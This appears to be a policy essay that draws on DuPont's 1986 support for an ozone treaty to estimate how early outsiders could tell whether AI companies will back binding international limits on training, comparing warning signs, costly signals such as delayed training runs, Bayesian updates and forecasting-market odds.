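A diplomat drafting an AI treaty would like to know in advance whether companies will support it. The warning time is the interval between when outsiders can see a condition and when a company changes its position. In DuPont's case, some signs were public for years, but outsiders could not see the company's own assessment.

### What outsiders could see before September 1986

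DuPont endorsed a treaty on September 26, 1986. The dates for its leading substitute, HFC-134a, come from Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*.

| Sign | When outsiders could see it | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat CFC prices | By the late 1970s, in government trade statistics | 7 years or more |
| Work on substitutes | DuPont identified HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980 | 6 to 10 years |
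| NRDC's suit against EPA | November 1984 | 22 months |
| The ozone hole | May 1985 | 16 months |
| EPA's court deadline | May 1986 | 4 months |
| The industry alliance's support for a global limit | September 16, 1986 | 10 days |
| DuPont's internal assessment | Not before the announcement | None |

The earliest signs were the least useful for timing. If an analyst had predicted every January from 1979 to 1986, based on the flat prices, that DuPont would accept a limit within two years, six of the eight predictions would have been wrong.

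A more dramatic false alarm came in 1975. Maxwell and Briscoe report that consumer companies abandoned CFC propellants, Oregon banned them, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. DuPont promised to stop production if the science showed that CFCs were harmful, but it did not change its position until 1986.

The signs looked even better in 1980. Prices were flat, DuPont had patented a process for a substitute, the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16% loss of ozone, and EPA proposed wider limits. But DuPont fought the proposal and soon stopped its research on substitutes.

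In 1980, EPA had no deadline that would have been hard to abandon. An analyst who ignored everything until a court set such a deadline would have had only four months' warning, but would have avoided both mistakes. The 1978 federal aerosol ban might still have misled the analyst, because it was a firm legal obligation and DuPont did not respond by asking for a treaty.

Opinion polls would not have given early warning. In a US poll from the winter of 1987–88, more than a year after DuPont's announcement, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. Dialogue Earth concludes that public pressure mattered little, which may go too far because its count of news stories ends in 1985, the year scientists reported the ozone hole. Still, officials and scientists were probably more alarmed than the public.

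### Public data on AI companies

The warning times and error rates in this table are rough estimates based on very few cases. A sign counts as misleading if no frontier company asks for a binding international rule within two years of it.

| Condition | Public data to watch | How often it appears | Estimated warning time | How often it would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | Company disclosures, state incident summaries, embedded evaluators' findings | Irregularly; California's summary is annual | 1 to 16 months | About 8 times in 10 |
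| A company's own evidence of danger | Risk reports, system cards, staff statements | With most major models | None to a few weeks | About 7 times in 10 |
| Loss of a lead | Capability indexes | Within days of most major releases | 6 months to 2 years | About 9 times in 10 |
| Falling margins | Price lists, quarterly filings | At any time; every three months | 1 to 10 years | About 9 times in 10 |
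| Legal exposure | Court calendars, insurers' exclusions and renewals | Continuously; most policies renew yearly | 1 to 3 years | About 9 times in 10 |
| A strict domestic rule that leaves out foreign rivals | Bills, votes, effective dates, court deadlines for agencies | Whenever legislatures or courts act | 4 to 18 months after the rule looks unavoidable | 9 times in 10 for a bill; perhaps half the time for a law |

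The range for incidents is based on how long companies took to respond in 2026 and 1986. After Hugging Face announced an intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI took 33 days to publish the details of its pause, and Amodei took 58 days to call for pacing. DuPont took 16 months after the news of the ozone hole to support international limits on CFCs. The 16-month figure is probably the better guide, because supporting a treaty is a larger step than pausing.

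Official data on incidents will arrive slowly. California will publish only an anonymized annual summary of companies' reports, starting in 2027. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could report sooner and might also reveal failures that harmed nobody outside the company.

A company's own evidence gives the least warning, because the company often publishes it with its new position. On the same day in June, Anthropic disclosed how much of its code Claude writes and called for a coordinated way to pause. OpenAI published its figures on automated research six days before Altman backed pacing. Leaks and resignations may come earlier, but they are hard to interpret from outside.

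Capability indexes are quick but erratic. In October the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An analyst could have concluded that most of the American lead was gone, but a month later Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The table's upper limit of two years is a guess. Britain had about five years' notice before the naval treaty of 1922, because Congress authorized the American fleet in 1916, but companies train models much faster than shipyards build battleships.

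Price lists can change on any day, and Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, must now publish quarterly results because its shares are publicly traded. DuPont's experience suggests that thin margins can last for years without changing a company's position. Thin margins indicate that a company may have less to lose from a rule, but not when it will act.

Lawsuits are slow, and their timing is hard to predict. NRDC and EPA took 18 months to reach a court-approved settlement. On the same schedule, California's suit against OpenAI would end in May 2028, but OpenAI could settle next month or fight for five years. Insurance changes spread more steadily. Most commercial policies last a year, so an insurer that adopts an exclusion can apply it to nearly all its customers within twelve months. But the prices AI companies pay for cover are usually private.

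The estimate for domestic rules comes from three cases. DuPont changed its position 4 months after a court set the EPA's deadline. Facebook accepted new global tax rules about 7 months after France enacted its digital tax. The airlines' association endorsed a global scheme 18 months after American airlines lost their case against the European carbon charge.

Bills are much less reliable signs than laws because most never pass. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. An enacted law can also mislead if it is mild or already binds foreign rivals. The frontier AI laws in California and Europe have firm dates, but no company has responded to them by asking for a treaty.

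The signs also depend on one another. A single bad incident could lead to staff protests, several bills and a lawsuit within a month, so an analyst who treated these as separate warnings would be too confident.

### Cheap and costly signals

When a company says it has changed its mind, outsiders still have to decide whether to believe it. A costly signal is an act, such as delaying a product, that a company would be unlikely to take if it were insincere. A good signal must be both costly and harder for an insincere company to justify than for a sincere one.

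The table ranks seven signals from weakest to strongest as evidence that a company would support a binding international rule. The order is a judgment, and details could change it.

| Signal | What it costs the company | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A speech | Almost nothing | It can stay vague or depend on what rivals do |
| A staff petition | Little, though it may embarrass managers | It does not commit the company |
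| A voluntary accord | Some staff time, and its reputation if it breaks the accord | The company may hope to prevent a law |
| Draft treaty language | A text that governments and critics can quote back | The company may expect that states will never adopt it |
| A delayed training run | Time against its rivals | The company may only be fixing its own problem |
| Acceptance of inspectors | Secrecy, and control over bad news | The company may choose the inspectors or limit their access |
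| Money spent on verification | Cash and skilled engineers | A small sum may be publicity |

Spending on verification ranks highest because much of it would be wasted without an international rule. A company may pause a training run or let in evaluators for its own reasons, such as protecting its systems or reassuring customers. It has much less use for equipment that lets one government check data centers in another country. The spending would have to be large, since a few million dollars is trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

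Draft treaty language is the hardest condition to place because how much a company gives up depends on the terms. A company that published a draft requiring annual reports would give up very little. If it endorsed the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would be agreeing not to train another frontier model while the treaty lasted, and its investors would react immediately. That endorsement would be stronger evidence of support for binding rules than any delay so far.

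Altman and Brockman's November post is an example of a signal that is easy to send. According to Constantin, they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The statement may be sincere, but it requires nothing of OpenAI until somebody decides that human control is at stake.

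The companies also gave up little when staff signed the July petition, which akrolsmir now lists with 1,386 signatories. Individual comments can reveal more than the number of signatures. Meta's Shengjia Zhao wrote that such measures work only if countries adopt them together, which goes further than anything Meta has said as a company.

Signals that require little sacrifice do come early. Amodei published his first essay on pacing eleven weeks before he announced the delayed training run. An analyst who waited for an act that required a large sacrifice would have been more certain but would have lost most of that time.

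### How small a costly act can be

Anthropic's six-week delay hurts the company but will probably do little to slow AI. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's forecasting model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the long first stage of building an AI model, and continued its other research.

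The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve its successors. Lifland expects this promise to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

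In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer almost too small to discuss. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if reaching very advanced capabilities takes six more generations of Claude, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could keep using older models for research in the meantime.

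Investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Reuters, which Parekh quotes. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Investors may also have thought the plan made an accident less likely, or that a law based on it would suit Anthropic.

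Outsiders can learn a lot about a company from an act that barely slows AI. A six-week delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic even if it sets AI as a whole back only three days. But companies that want credit for restraint have an incentive to find acts that only look like sacrifices, so outsiders should estimate for themselves how much the company gives up.

### One update with numbers

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has really come to favor binding international rules. Of 100 such companies, 10 would have changed their minds.

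The company then spends heavily on verification. Suppose 60% of companies that had changed would do this, and 20% of those that had not, so this spending is three times as likely if the change is real. Then 6 of the 10 companies that had changed would spend heavily, and so would 18 of the 90 that had not. The chance that this company has changed is 6 out of 24, or 25%.

A speech changes the estimate much less. If 96% of the companies that had changed would give one, and 80% of the others would too, a speech is only 1.2 times as likely from a company that has changed. Out of 100 companies, 10 of which had changed, an average of 9.6 that had changed and 72 that hadn't would give a speech. A speech therefore raises the chance that a company has changed from 10% to about 12%.

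Repeated evidence helps only if each piece is independent. Two independent acts as strong as the spending on verification would raise the chance to 50%. Five independent speeches would raise it to about 22%, but a company that gives one speech to improve its reputation will readily give four more, so the later speeches add almost no evidence.

If the company had every opportunity to spend money on verification and did not, the chance that it had changed would fall to about 5%. Four of the 10 companies that had changed would not spend, along with 72 of the 90 that had not changed, so only 4 of those 76 companies would have changed.

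### Forecasts of an international agreement

Forecasting sites offer a more direct estimate, though of what governments will do. Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and Manifold is a market where people bet with play money. Their questions differ a great deal in wording:

- Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the United States and China will sign such a treaty.
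- Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* asks whether both will belong to one.
- Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires an enforced halt or strict limit. Either all the major powers must adopt it, or a coalition must commit to enforcing it on the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.
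- Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* asks about a joint statement by the two governments.
- Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) covers only autonomous weapons.

| Event | Date of the forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US and China sign an AI treaty | November 2025 | 35% before 2030, 58% before 2035, 70% before 2040 |
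| US and China are party to an AI treaty | October 2024 | 20% for 2030, 30% for 2035, 37% for 2040 |
| Enforced moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | March 2026 | 23% |
| Joint US–China commitment to a safety benchmark by the end of 2027 | May 2026 | 25% |
| US signs a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031 | October 2025 | 5% |

The probability of being party to a treaty is only slightly more than half the probability of signing one. That is plausible, since a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves, but different people may also have answered the two questions. Because the wording includes "monitors", a treaty under which the two countries only exchanged information about large training runs might count, even though it would limit nobody.

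None of these forecasts accounts for the July incident or anything after it. Some are also weak evidence, because only nine people had traded in the moratorium market and none in the benchmark market, so the benchmark market's 25% reflects no bets. The most-cited figure, a 35% chance over roughly four years, works out to about 10% a year, so after a year without a treaty it should have fallen to about 28% unless events had made a treaty more likely. Whether the events of 2026 did so is a matter of judgment. Writing in September in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation.

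Traders also bet on what companies will do. On October 10, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A similar market could let traders bet on whether a named company will, by a given date, publicly request a treaty that limits its own training. That would test the conditions more directly than a market on what the United States and China will sign.

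New forecasts are becoming easier to get. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and an analyst needs those to estimate how much more likely a company would be to support a treaty if a serious incident occurred. The estimate compares a forecast with the incident to one without it, and only one of the two can be checked, because the incident either happens or it doesn't.

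### Whether companies lead governments or follow them

Companies have mostly followed governments on binding rules. DuPont endorsed a treaty 18 months after governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention, and only after a court had set EPA a deadline. But it later announced a phase-out six months before EPA's administrator called for one. Airlines and technology companies backed global rules after governments had begun to impose their own.

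AI companies seemed to be ahead of the US and Chinese governments in September 2026. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that rival company heads backed Amodei's essay within a day, while Washington and Beijing had not joined them. Two days later, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). By the end of the month, the two governments had agreed on a superintelligence dialogue and incident channel, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

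The sequence suggests that the companies influenced the agenda, but does not prove it. The two governments had already held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024. US officials had also begun restricting particular frontier models in June, before the companies asked for shared limits. And the governments agreed on something much weaker than Amodei had proposed.

Governments may also have to go first for a practical reason. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues earlier published a scenario in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), they now think it may be good to start at home and expand from there. Domestic limits would also slow China somewhat, because the American models its developers learn from would be less capable and the research they could steal would be less advanced.

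If that happens, companies will probably argue over the American law first and turn to a treaty only once that law binds them, as German carmakers did with catalytic converters. A vote in Congress on a pacing law would then be a better early sign that companies will support a treaty than a speech about global cooperation.
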